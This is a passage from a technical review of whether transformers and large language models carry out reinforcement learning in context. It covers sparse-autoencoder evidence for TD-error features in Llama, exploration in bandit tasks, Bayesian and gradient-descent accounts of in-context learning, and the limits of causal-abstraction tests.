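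Even the random-walk model used its map only some of the time. After two or three steps, it was always right, largely because it favoured reversing its last move. Its accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and rose above 96 per cent after 30, when it had almost stopped favouring reversals. The same weights thus contained a crude rule for short prompts and a map for long ones, and an analysis at a single prompt length would have found only one.

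Fang and Rajan also examined a six-layer network and state codes without any built-in similarity between neighbouring places, but these checks did not change the training target or the basic task. Caching has now been found in two quite different transformers and is the part of their account most likely to hold elsewhere. The strategies for grids and trees probably depend on the mazes, and the networks may lack value estimates because their training never required any.

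## Value estimates and error signals in language models

Nearly all the networks in the previous sections trained on reward tasks, mazes or regression problems. A language model trains mainly on text to predict the next token, so there is less reason to expect it to learn a reinforcement learning rule. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, reported the first evidence that one may have done so. They gave Llama 3 70B reward tasks written in English and found internal signals that resembled TD errors and Q-values.

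### The two-step task

In each episode, Llama chose left or right twice. The first choice led to a state called "apple" or "orange" and earned nothing. The second earned some number of points and ended the episode. The same choices always had the same results, and the prompt contained a record of all earlier episodes.

Demircan and colleagues ran the task 100 times, with 30 episodes per run. They chose the actions at random for the first seven episodes to make exploration easier, and Llama chose them after that. It earned significantly more than chance and often found the best pair of choices. The smaller Llama 3 8B performed at about chance.

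The researchers then fitted three models of behaviour to the larger model's choices. They scored each one by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the fitted model gives a higher probability to Llama's choices.

| Fitted model | Assumption about Llama's choices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | They depend on immediate and later rewards | 2,729 |
| Reward-only Q-learning | They depend on immediate rewards | 2,864 |
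| Repetition | Llama repeats whatever action was most common in that state | 5,745 |

Q-learning's advantage over the reward-only version was consistent across runs (p = 0.001) but small. Llama made 4,600 of the choices itself. If the fits cover only those choices, random guessing would score about 3,190, and the typical probability assigned to Llama's actual choice would be 0.55 under Q-learning and 0.54 under the reward-only version.

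The reward-only version is also easy to outperform. The first choice never earns points, so this version values both first actions at zero and has to guess between them. Any method that tracks which first choice came before a good score will do better. The task has only four possible paths, and the best one has an 87 per cent chance of appearing in the seven random episodes, so Llama could often have found it in the prompt and repeated it.

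In response to a similar objection from a reviewer, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) tested a look-up model in the conference version of the paper. This model favours the action taken in the same state during the best episode so far. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better. This counts against one simple rule, but not against a rule that draws on several past episodes, or against planning with remembered transitions. Llama's version of the two-step task lacks the random transitions that help to separate planning from model-free learning in psychologists' original task.

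### A feature that resembles the TD error

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, or blocks, and its residual stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token. Each number can take part in representing many unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training minimises

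‖h − h̃‖² + β‖f‖₁²

where h is the original vector, h̃ is the reconstruction and f is the list of feature activities. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block. The 18,000 training vectors came from the two-step task and from two variants in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. They recorded each vector at the word "pick", just before an action. Then they ran a Q-learner on the same experience and looked for features that rose and fell with its estimates.

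A feature in block 34 matched the TD error best, with a correlation of 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variance. The feature's activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected state. Features that tracked Q-values appeared gradually across the blocks.

To test whether Llama relied on the block-34 feature, the researchers replaced the vector in that block with a reconstruction in which the feature was zero. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning when they instead deleted the feature in that block that correlated least with the TD error. They also intervened much more strongly on the block-34 feature, which the first version of the paper describes as clamping it at −10 and the published version as scaling it by −10. Features in later blocks then correlated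 much less with both Q-values and TD errors.

### Predicting a Q-learner's moves

In the second task, Llama predicted each next move of 50 Q-learning agents from a record of their earlier moves and rewards. The researchers had trained the agents to cross a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of −1 for each move until they reached the goal, which earned +1. Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but the agents also became more repetitive, so it might simply have been memorising their routes. The researchers therefore gave it the same moves with rewards set randomly to +1 or −1. Its predictions were worse, which means it had been using the rewards.

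Llama's features again correlated best with the Q-values of the agent that produced the record. They correlated less with reward-only values and with the values of a Q-learner trained on the scrambled rewards. The researchers then deleted four features, one from each of four blocks, whose correlations with the TD error were all at least 0.75. This made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while control deletions had little effect.

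The results of two further controls fit Q-learning less well. Removing the rewards from the prompt made no difference while the agents were exploring, and only a modest difference afterwards. Swapping the signs of the rewards, so that reaching the goal lost a point and every other move gained one, did less harm than removing them. A Q-learner given the swapped record would learn to avoid the goal, so it should have predicted the agents' moves very badly. Llama may have used the one unusual reward mainly as a sign of where the goal was.

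Demircan and colleagues later added a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting point in each episode. The look-up model did no better than chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. They concluded that Llama was doing TD learning. But the grid prompts give the agent's position as coordinates, such as "0, 1". A model that had inferred the goal's coordinates could compare them with the current position and predict a move toward the goal from any position, much as the navigation agent in the previous section seemed to do. Q-values in an open grid also depend mainly on the distance to the goal, so a feature for distance would correlate with them.

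### A graph without rewards

TD errors can also be used to learn which states tend to follow which, without any rewards. The learner keeps the successor representation, mentioned in the previous section, as a matrix M with one row M(s) of expected discounted visits for each starting state s. Its error is

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′) − M(s)

where 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere.

The researchers built a graph of 15 words in three clusters and gave Llama a random walk of 401 words. Every word had four neighbours, so no predictor could be right more than 25 per cent of the time. Llama reached that accuracy after about 100 steps. Its internal vectors came to reflect the three clusters, although it did not need the clusters to predict the next word.

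| Quantity | Highest correlation with Llama's features |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| One-step transition probabilities | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next word | 0.18 |

Deleting the feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent and made the clusters less distinct. Other features that matched the TD error soon reappeared in later blocks, so Llama either recomputed the signal or stored it in more than one place.

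These results are good evidence that Llama represents more than one-step transitions. They are weaker evidence that it learned the longer-range structure through TD errors. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

A network could therefore get the same M by counting transitions and combining them over several steps. The TD error in this task also contains 1ₛ, a marker for the current word, so a feature that only recognised one word might correlate with the error.

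### What else the features could be

A feature that tracks surprise or reward can resemble the TD error, because these quantities often change together. The table shows when they differ, leaving out discounting:

| Event | TD error | Reward-only error | Reward | Surprise (size of TD error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected 5 points, received 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Expected 5 points, received 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
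| Expected 5 points, received 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected a state worth 5, reached one worth 8, no points | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The third event separates the TD error from surprise, and the fourth separates it from reward. An experiment could present many events of these two kinds and check whether the feature has the right sign and size each time. In the reward tasks, Demircan and colleagues compared the TD error with the reward-only error, which also correlated strongly with some features on the grid. The graph task was the only one in which they compared the TD error with surprise.

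The way they calculated the TD error makes the correlations harder to interpret. They averaged it over past transitions. In the two-step task they used the last four because this gave a good fit to both Llama's behaviour and its internal vectors, so the correlation of 0.58 partly reflects a setting chosen to improve the match. In the other two tasks they averaged over the whole history. This average changes slowly and shrinks as the Q-learner improves, so a feature that only tracked how far a run had progressed could also correlate with it.

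The researchers trained the autoencoders on the same tasks in which they looked for TD errors. Vectors from one small game differ in little except the state, the recent choices and the points, so most features will correlate with some reinforcement learning quantity. A feature that represents bad news or a broken pattern in ordinary text could look like a TD error here. Training autoencoders on general text would show what else activates such a feature. The researchers acknowledge that their autoencoders are task-specific.

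The deletions show that the feature affects behaviour, but not what it does. The control was the feature least related to the TD error, and that feature may have had little to do with the task. An equally active feature for reward or surprise would have been a better comparison.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, give a reason to be cautious about such deletions. They studied Llama 3.1 70B as it played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. One autoencoder feature had a correlation of 0.73 with uncertainty, measured by how rarely the model had tried an element. This was higher than the 0.58 for the TD feature in the two-step task. Yet when they deleted the feature, most of the model's moves became invalid, so it must have done something more basic than guide exploration.

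Deleting a feature or multiplying it by −10 is also cruder than the test proposed in the first section, which raises the TD error for a single transition. That increase should leave the estimates for unrelated actions unchanged.

#### Other models and the missing circuit

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on two other 2024 models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The results on the grid and graph tasks were similar to Llama's. On the two-step task, both models did worse than Llama and Q-learning predicted their choices less well, yet their features correlated with Q-values and TD errors about as strongly. The correlations are therefore not peculiar to Llama, and the results suggest that a model can have such features without being good at the task. The results for Gemma and Qwen cover behaviour and correlations, but not deletions. Running the same analysis on Llama 3 8B,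 which never learned the task, would be a useful control.

The Llama study does not identify the attention heads that would carry out the update, but it raises the question of whether induction heads could produce the signals it found. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated pattern.

Several members of the same team studied induction heads in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025). They gave sequences of random tokens, in which the right continuation depended on the wider context, to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Some induction heads in later layers learned from the prompt which earlier continuation to attend to. When the researchers deleted all the induction heads, the two smaller models performed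 at chance. They also deleted a single earlier head that passes information forward from the preceding token. An induction head in the next layer still found earlier continuations, but mostly from the wrong context.

This is the kind of circuit-level account that the TD hypothesis still lacks, but the sequences contained no rewards. Heads like these might let a model look up what it did in a similar situation. To learn from rewards, it would also have to link each reward to the action before it. A token in a language model cannot attend to later tokens, so the vector for an action contains no information about the reward that followed. The model has to combine the two at a later token, and a search for the circuit could start with the tokens that state the points.

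### Confidence signals in newer models

Two 2026 papers report value signals of a different kind. In both, the value concerns the model's chances of success with its own answer.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will complete it correctly. Their TD error is the change in that probability from one paragraph to the next. Using probes on models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, they found that fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers in a hidden vector were enough to predict the value. They call these "value neurons". A similar group predicts the TD error, and they call these "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors.

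In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, setting the value neurons to zero in a single early layer, about 1 per cent of that layer's neurons, reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four such layers. Deleting random neurons instead left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Deleting the value neurons in one of these layers barely affected the recall of facts. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with unusually active neurons, whose deletion could disrupt the model for other reasons. This version of Qwen had also been further trained by reinforcement learning, so the deletions do not show what training on text alone produces.

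The prompts in these experiments contained no rewards. A model can estimate its chances of solving a mathematics problem from what it learned in training, whereas in-context Q-learning has to estimate values from the rewards in the prompt.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, come closer to in-context reinforcement learning because their prompts contain rewards. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs according to a hidden rule, such as "include a metaphor", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They then ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations. In the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule, they averaged Qwen's hidden vectors before and after the words that satisfied it. They call the difference, after minus before, the value axis. On 25 new rules, this direction separated the text before those words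 from the text after them almost perfectly.

Moving Qwen's hidden vectors along this axis changed its behaviour on other tasks. Raising the value made it more likely to call its partial solutions to mathematics problems correct and less likely to go back and correct itself, while lowering the value made it backtrack more. This is good causal evidence that Qwen has an internal signal of whether things are going well.

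But the signal does not work like a Q-function, which estimates the value of each available action. Raising one of those estimates should change the model's choice, yet when Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a list, Qwen did not choose it more often. They conclude that the signal reflects the model's confidence in the course it is taking, not how desirable an option is. A model could use such a signal to decide when to change its approach, but control by Q-learning also needs estimates that compare the available actions.

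### How language models behave when they have to explore

An agent that learns from rewards also has to try actions whose results it does not know. Llama had little need to do this in the two-step task because of the seven random episodes.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested models on multi-armed bandits and found that, in most set-ups, the model often never chose the best arm again after a few early rounds. This happened much more often than with UCB or Thompson sampling. Three set-ups with GPT-4 avoided it, but in two of them the model spread its choices too evenly.

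Later work found similar problems. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled on a worse arm early unless the prompt told them to explore. Even with that instruction, they had trouble when two arms' payoff probabilities differed by only 0.2. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes short-sighted, greedy choices as the default for most language models. Training them on bandits, by imitation or reinforcement learning, gave them strategies that still worked over periods six times longer than those in training. The strategies from reinforcement learning transferred more reliably to other kinds of bandit.

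Getting stuck is evidence against UCB or Thompson sampling inside these models, but not against Q-learning. Suppose both arms start with an estimate of zero, and a Q-learner pulls the worse arm first and gets a reward. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will keep pulling that arm and never find out that the other is better. A model could therefore compute values correctly and still explore badly.

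Biases in how models respond to rewards are more informative about the update itself. Schubert and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the Llama study, concluded in 2024 that in-context learners update their beliefs asymmetrically. Standard Q-learning uses the same step size whether a reward is better or worse than expected, so it would need at least one more parameter to describe such a learner. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports another bias, in which expectations attached to the meanings of words, called semantic priors, affect exploration and exploitation in context. A pure reinforcement learning algorithm would treat the names of the actions as arbitrary labels, but a language model has associations with them from its training. Researchers who fit Q-learning to the model's choices will miss these associations unless they vary the names.

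Knowledge from training can also help. In Little Alchemy 2, players who know that fire and water make steam have an advantage over those who try combinations at random. Pan and colleagues gave each model 500 attempts:

| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The weaker models mostly tried elements they had rarely used, and gave little weight to which elements would open up further combinations. The o1 model, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, took both into account. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so o1's score shows how quickly findings about exploration can go out of date. A model that reasons in text can compare options over many forward passes, so o1's success reveals little about what a single pass computes.

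Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, make the strongest claim from behaviour. They gave GPT-4.1 problems such as combining four numbers to make 24, and had it attempt each one repeatedly. After each attempt, they added the answer and its numerical reward to the prompt. Answers improved as the prompt grew, and performance fell when they left out the rewards or kept the prompt short. They call this a "duck test" for reinforcement learning, meaning that a process that looks and behaves like reinforcement learning probably is reinforcement learning.

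The test shows that GPT-4.1 uses the rewards, but it cannot show which algorithm, if any, the model runs. Some prompts included an instruction to produce the best answer based on the earlier answers with the highest rewards. A model that follows this instruction will improve by imitating and varying its best attempts, without estimating a value for each action. Other prompts included an instruction to give an answer unlike any before, so exploration also came partly from the instructions.

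### Q-values computed outside the model

A language model can also be part of Q-learning without computing Q-values itself. In-context policy iteration, which Brooks and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2022, uses the model as a simulator. The prompt contains past transitions. For each available action, an outer program prompts the model to predict the reward and next state, then a next action, and so on for several steps. The program adds up the discounted rewards from each of these simulated continuations, or rollouts, and takes the action with the highest total.

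In the four-transition example from the first section, the program would start one rollout in A with left and another with right. Suppose the model predicts the transitions correctly and continues each rollout sensibly for three steps, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| First action | Predicted rewards | Estimated Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 |

The program chooses left and adds the real result to the record. The model uses the agent's recent behaviour to predict the later actions in a rollout, so when the agent's choices improve, the rollouts and their Q-values improve too. The method is policy iteration because it alternates between evaluating a policy and acting on the evaluation.

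Here, the program calculates Q-values as sums from generated text and compares the actions with an ordinary line of code. The model only has to predict rewards, transitions and plausible actions, which is close to the text prediction it was trained to do. An agent built this way can improve through its prompt even if no feature inside the model resembles a Q-value or a TD error.

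## Other explanations and the tests that separate them

A network that improves as its prompt fills with rewards may be running TD learning or Q-learning, but other mechanisms could produce the same improvement. With task inference, the network recognizes a familiar task. With Bayesian averaging, it averages the solutions to all the familiar tasks, weighting each by how well that task explains the prompt. With retrieval, it finds the situations in the prompt most similar to the current one and repeats what worked there. It may also follow a procedure that isn't in any textbook, like the rule for tree mazes in Fang and Rajan's network.

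Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a Bayesian account for language models. Distant parts of a document usually belong together, so a model that predicts text well has to infer what they have in common, which the paper calls a latent concept. When the same model reads a prompt of examples, it infers the concept that the examples share. In symbols,

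P(y | prompt) = Σ_c P(y | c, prompt) P(c | prompt)

where y is the continuation and c ranges over the concepts learned in training. As examples accumulate, nearly all the weight usually falls on one concept, and averaging becomes hard to tell from task inference. The posterior sampling that describes the Decision-Pretrained Transformer uses the same kind of average over tasks.

Both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned in context on a small synthetic dataset, so the account does not depend on attention. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account to large language models and uses it to explain why adding a vector to a model's hidden states can change its behaviour much as examples in the prompt do.

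### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Suppose a network trained on only two regression tasks, y = x and y = 3x, with a little noise in the labels. Bayesian averaging gives each stored weight w an importance proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. The table compares this method with least squares, which fits w to the prompt, and with retrieval, which copies the label of the nearest example. The final input is always 3.

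| Examples in the prompt | Least squares | Averaging over w = 1 and w = 3 | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), (2, 6): familiar | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4): unfamiliar | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, 5), (2, 10): unfamiliar | 15 | 9 | 10 |

Least squares and Bayesian averaging give the same prediction on the familiar task. They also match when w is 2, because the two stored weights fit the examples equally badly and their average is 2. They differ when w is 5, where averaging settles on 3, the closest stored weight. An unfamiliar task is therefore a useful test only if the candidates' predictions differ on it. An empty prompt also separates them, since averaging predicts 6 and a learner that starts from w = 0 predicts 0.

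The same problem arises with values. Suppose left is worth 1 and right is worth 0 in half of the training environments, and the reverse holds in the other half. A network that stores both sets of values and averages them starts with estimates of 0.5 and 0.5. After one informative reward, the estimates move to 1 and 0. A probe would find Q-values in this network that change in response to rewards, even though the network never performs a TD update. The features in Llama that track Q-values could therefore come from stored values or from learning.

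### How the number of training tasks changes the solution

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two kinds of solution in trained transformers. Each task was a random vector w with eight entries, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on a fixed set of M tasks, and repeated this for values of M up to about a million.

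They compared each network with two predictors. The first is a memorising predictor, which averages over the M training tasks by the formula above. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal if w can be any vector from the normal distribution that produced the tasks. The training loss favours the memorising predictor because it has the lowest possible error on the training tasks.

| Number of training tasks | Behaviour of the network | Effect of more training data on the same tasks |
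|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Matches the memorising predictor and does badly on new tasks | Moves it closer to the memorising predictor |
| About 1,000 to 16,384 | Beats the memorising predictor on new tasks | Moves it away from ridge regression |
| 32,768 or more | Close to ridge regression, including on new tasks | Moves it closer to ridge regression |

The last column shows the most surprising result. With 32,768 tasks, the standard training run contained about 3,900 prompts per task, and memorising the tasks would have reduced the training loss. Extra training still moved the network towards the general solution. The switch came at the same number of tasks whether the researchers doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

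The network may have memorised the training tasks imprecisely, which would also help it with new ones. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a bell curve around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this predictor. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks did poorly on these, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

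The number of tasks at the switch grew only in proportion to the problem's dimension, from roughly 16,000 in 8 dimensions to 65,000 in 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so the larger networks cannot have succeeded by storing a task close to every new one.

This is good evidence that sufficiently varied training can produce a general solution. It is weaker evidence that the solution is "non-Bayesian", as the paper calls it, because ridge regression is itself a Bayesian average over a continuous range of tasks.

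#### Competing strategies in one network

Later work found that the general solution may not last. Park, Lubana and colleagues (*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, 2024) trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences drawn from a set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them. A network could retrieve the training chains that best matched the sequence, or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either method could use how often each state occurred, or which state followed which.

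Counting states and counting transitions lead to different predictions. After the sequence A B A B A B A, a method that only counts states predicts A with probability 4/7. A method that counts transitions favours B, because B has always followed A. Shuffling the sequence preserves the state counts but destroys the transitions. If a network's predictions barely change after shuffling, it probably relies on the state counts.

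Park and colleagues found all four combinations. The dominant one depended on the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the prompt. A weighted mixture of the four reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly. With 128 training chains, the error on both familiar and new chains dropped after about 600 training steps. The error on new chains then rose again as the network went back to retrieving familiar ones.

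Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation for this reversal. They model a network's prediction as

p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (general prediction)

and assume that p depends on training through

log[p/(1 − p)] = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A list of thousands of tasks takes far more space than the formula for ridge regression.

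Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network prefers the simple general solution. The loss term grows with N and eventually favours memorising. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK would quadruple N*. More training tasks increase ΔK. They also eventually shrink ΔL, because the two predictors become more alike. With enough tasks, the switch can therefore require more training than any realistic run provides.

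Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, on classification and on predicting the next ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions. They fitted only α, γ and a third number used to calculate ΔK. For regression, the model explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. For the urns, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers'.

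The results of the urn experiments conflict with those of Raventós and colleagues when there are many training tasks. Even then, the networks in the urn experiments kept drifting very slowly towards memorising, so what looks like a permanent switch away from memorising may be a very long delay before it. The disagreement matters less over ordinary training times, because a long enough delay has the same practical effect.

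These results mean that an in-context reinforcement learning algorithm found at one point in training may be gone later. A network can also lose general behaviour without lacking capacity. In the study by Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks memorised more, apparently because the extra complexity hindered them less. The TD experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this pattern, since TD did not emerge when every training task shared the same transition probabilities or features.

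The model predicts a network's outputs without using its weights, which makes it useful for forecasting when the network will generalise. It does not explain how the network computes either prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose settings in which two predictors explain most of the behaviour, while a language model could have many more.

### Does in-context learning in language models resemble gradient descent?

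The gradient-step construction for regression may not describe language models, which train on text. In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that language models learn from examples in a prompt as if gradient descent on those examples were fine-tuning their weights. Two other groups tested the claim on models that are now several generations old.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each dataset, the researchers measured how examples in the prompt changed the output of each attention layer, and how fine-tuning on the same examples changed it. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They made the same comparison for the attention weights.

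Their most useful addition was a control: a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context.

| Dataset | Attention output, trained | Attention output, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
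| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained model's attention outputs resembled fine-tuning about as much as the trained model's did, so that similarity cannot be evidence of a learned algorithm. Deutch and colleagues describe the results for attention weights the same way, but the trained model scored clearly higher on that measure for SST5 and Subj, so the attention weights give less support to their conclusion. They also found that the original way of scaling the vectors could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

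The claim also has a structural problem. Fine-tuning sends information backwards from the output, so the change to an early layer depends on later layers, whereas in a forward pass an early layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Deutch and colleagues devised a form of gradient descent that follows this order by training each layer on its own intermediate prediction. Averaged over six datasets, it raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34, but both remained low.

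#### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent by changing the order of the examples. If in-context learning were equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples should affect both in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order does not affect its result.

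With the contradictory examples (1, 2) and (1, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.5, averaging the errors gives a weight of 1.5 in either order. Updating after each example gives 2.5 in the order shown and 2 in reverse. Order sensitivity therefore rules out the averaged version but not the sequential one, as Deutch and colleagues pointed out in reply.

Shen and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They put eight news examples into the prompt of LLaMA-7B in ten different orders and measured how much its predicted probabilities varied. They varied more than those of models fine-tuned by averaged gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a common variant. This counts against the procedures they tried, though other step sizes or update rules could be more sensitive to order.

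Exact Bayesian inference over independent examples also ignores their order, so the result is equally hard to reconcile with the simplest Bayesian account. The networks of Xie, Liang and colleagues were sensitive to order too, even though their paper explains in-context learning as Bayesian inference. A real network can at most approximate either method.

A more informative test is to predict the effect of a particular reordering. In the four-transition example from the first section, one pass of Q-learning leaves the estimates for both actions in A at zero, because the row for taking left in A comes before the row with the reward. If the rewarded row comes first, the same pass raises the estimate for left in A to 0.225. A version that averages over the rows gives the same estimates in either order. If this change strengthened a model's preference for left, that would be evidence for sequential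 updates, provided the model did not also respond to irrelevant changes in order.

#### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples they had put in its prompt and compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. The fine-tuning and in-context learning lists overlapped less than two in-context learning lists produced with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed much more data. On AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, its accuracy was 0.42 with 8 examples and 0.69 with 512, while in-context learning reached a comparable level with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the task and uses what it already knows, which is task inference.

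These findings are strong evidence against the claim that a language model fine-tunes its entire network in context. They are much weaker evidence on whether it fits a small internal model, such as the vector w in a Q-function. Shen and colleagues tried to test this possibility by fine-tuning only the value matrices of one layer. This is a poor substitute because, in the regression construction, those matrices stay fixed and w exists only through its effect on the hidden vectors. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model.

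They also argue that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is weak evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden vectors fills a matrix with non-zero entries without changing what the network computes.

The two accounts are still used side by side. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) describes in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, notes that transformers can implement gradient-based learning, and compares attention to a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging the labels of similar inputs. It proposes comparing transformers' predictions with practically exact Bayesian predictions on small and moderate-sized problems, which would show how close a network comes to the ideal answer.

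### When a mechanism counts as a learning algorithm

Matching an algorithm's outputs is weak evidence that a network runs that algorithm, because different sequences of steps can end in the same answer. Shen and colleagues compare this to sorting, where two methods can produce the same list. Gradient descent, Newton's method and the direct formula all lead to the same regression weights, so the more accurate a network is, the harder it is to identify its method from its final predictions.

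A network's intermediate states narrow down which algorithm it could be running. Fu and colleagues, for instance, used the predictions of successive layers to argue against plain gradient descent. But hidden vectors don't come with labels such as "TD error" or "value estimate", so researchers need a map from those vectors to the algorithm's variables. To test such a map with causal abstraction, they change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both produce the same output.

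In the four-transition example, the estimate for right in B is 0.5 after the first pass. Raising that row's TD error by 0.2 should increase the estimate to 0.6. After the second pass, the estimate for left in A should then be 0.27 instead of 0.225. There is no particular reason to expect these changes from a network that averages stored solutions.

#### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even successful interventions can be uninformative. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

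In an extreme case, a network's hidden vectors might preserve the whole prompt while the network chooses actions by a crude rule that happens to agree with Q-learning on the test prompts. A sufficiently flexible map could recover the prompt from the hidden vector, run Q-learning on it and label the values as the network's. To simulate an intervention, the map could find a hidden vector that makes the network choose the action Q-learning would choose after the intervention. The match would be perfect even though the map, not the network, was running Q-learning.

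Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps. That restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without that assumption there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews the disagreement. Some neuroscientists consider linear maps too permissive, while others consider them needlessly restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store them in a clearly non-linear form, but according to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly.

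The proof allows maps of any complexity, so claims about a network's algorithm can still be meaningful when the map is restricted. Researchers can choose a simple map using one set of tasks, freeze it, and test its predictions on tasks with a different structure. They can also give rival algorithms maps of the same complexity and repeat the procedure on an untrained network, as Deutch and colleagues did for their similarity scores. If Q-learning fits no better than Bayesian averaging, or fits the untrained network just as well, the map explains the fit.

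Even a linear map needs these checks, because it can connect the same feature to more than one algorithm when several quantities rise and fall together, as reward, surprise and the TD error did in the Llama experiments.

#### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Success outside the training distribution is good evidence that a model isn't relying on a stored list of solutions. It does not identify the algorithm, since a model that plans with remembered transitions may do as well as a Q-learner. Failure does not prove that a model lacks a learning algorithm either. The one-layer regression network takes a gradient step, but it fails when the inputs double in size because its step size is fixed in the weights.

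The most persuasive case for Q-learning would therefore combine the tests by showing that a simple map, fixed in advance, predicts how much changing a TD error alters later estimates, even in environments unlike those in training. No language-model experiment described here meets this standard. The small networks whose weights researchers have compared directly with a construction come closest.

### The dispute over "learning to learn"

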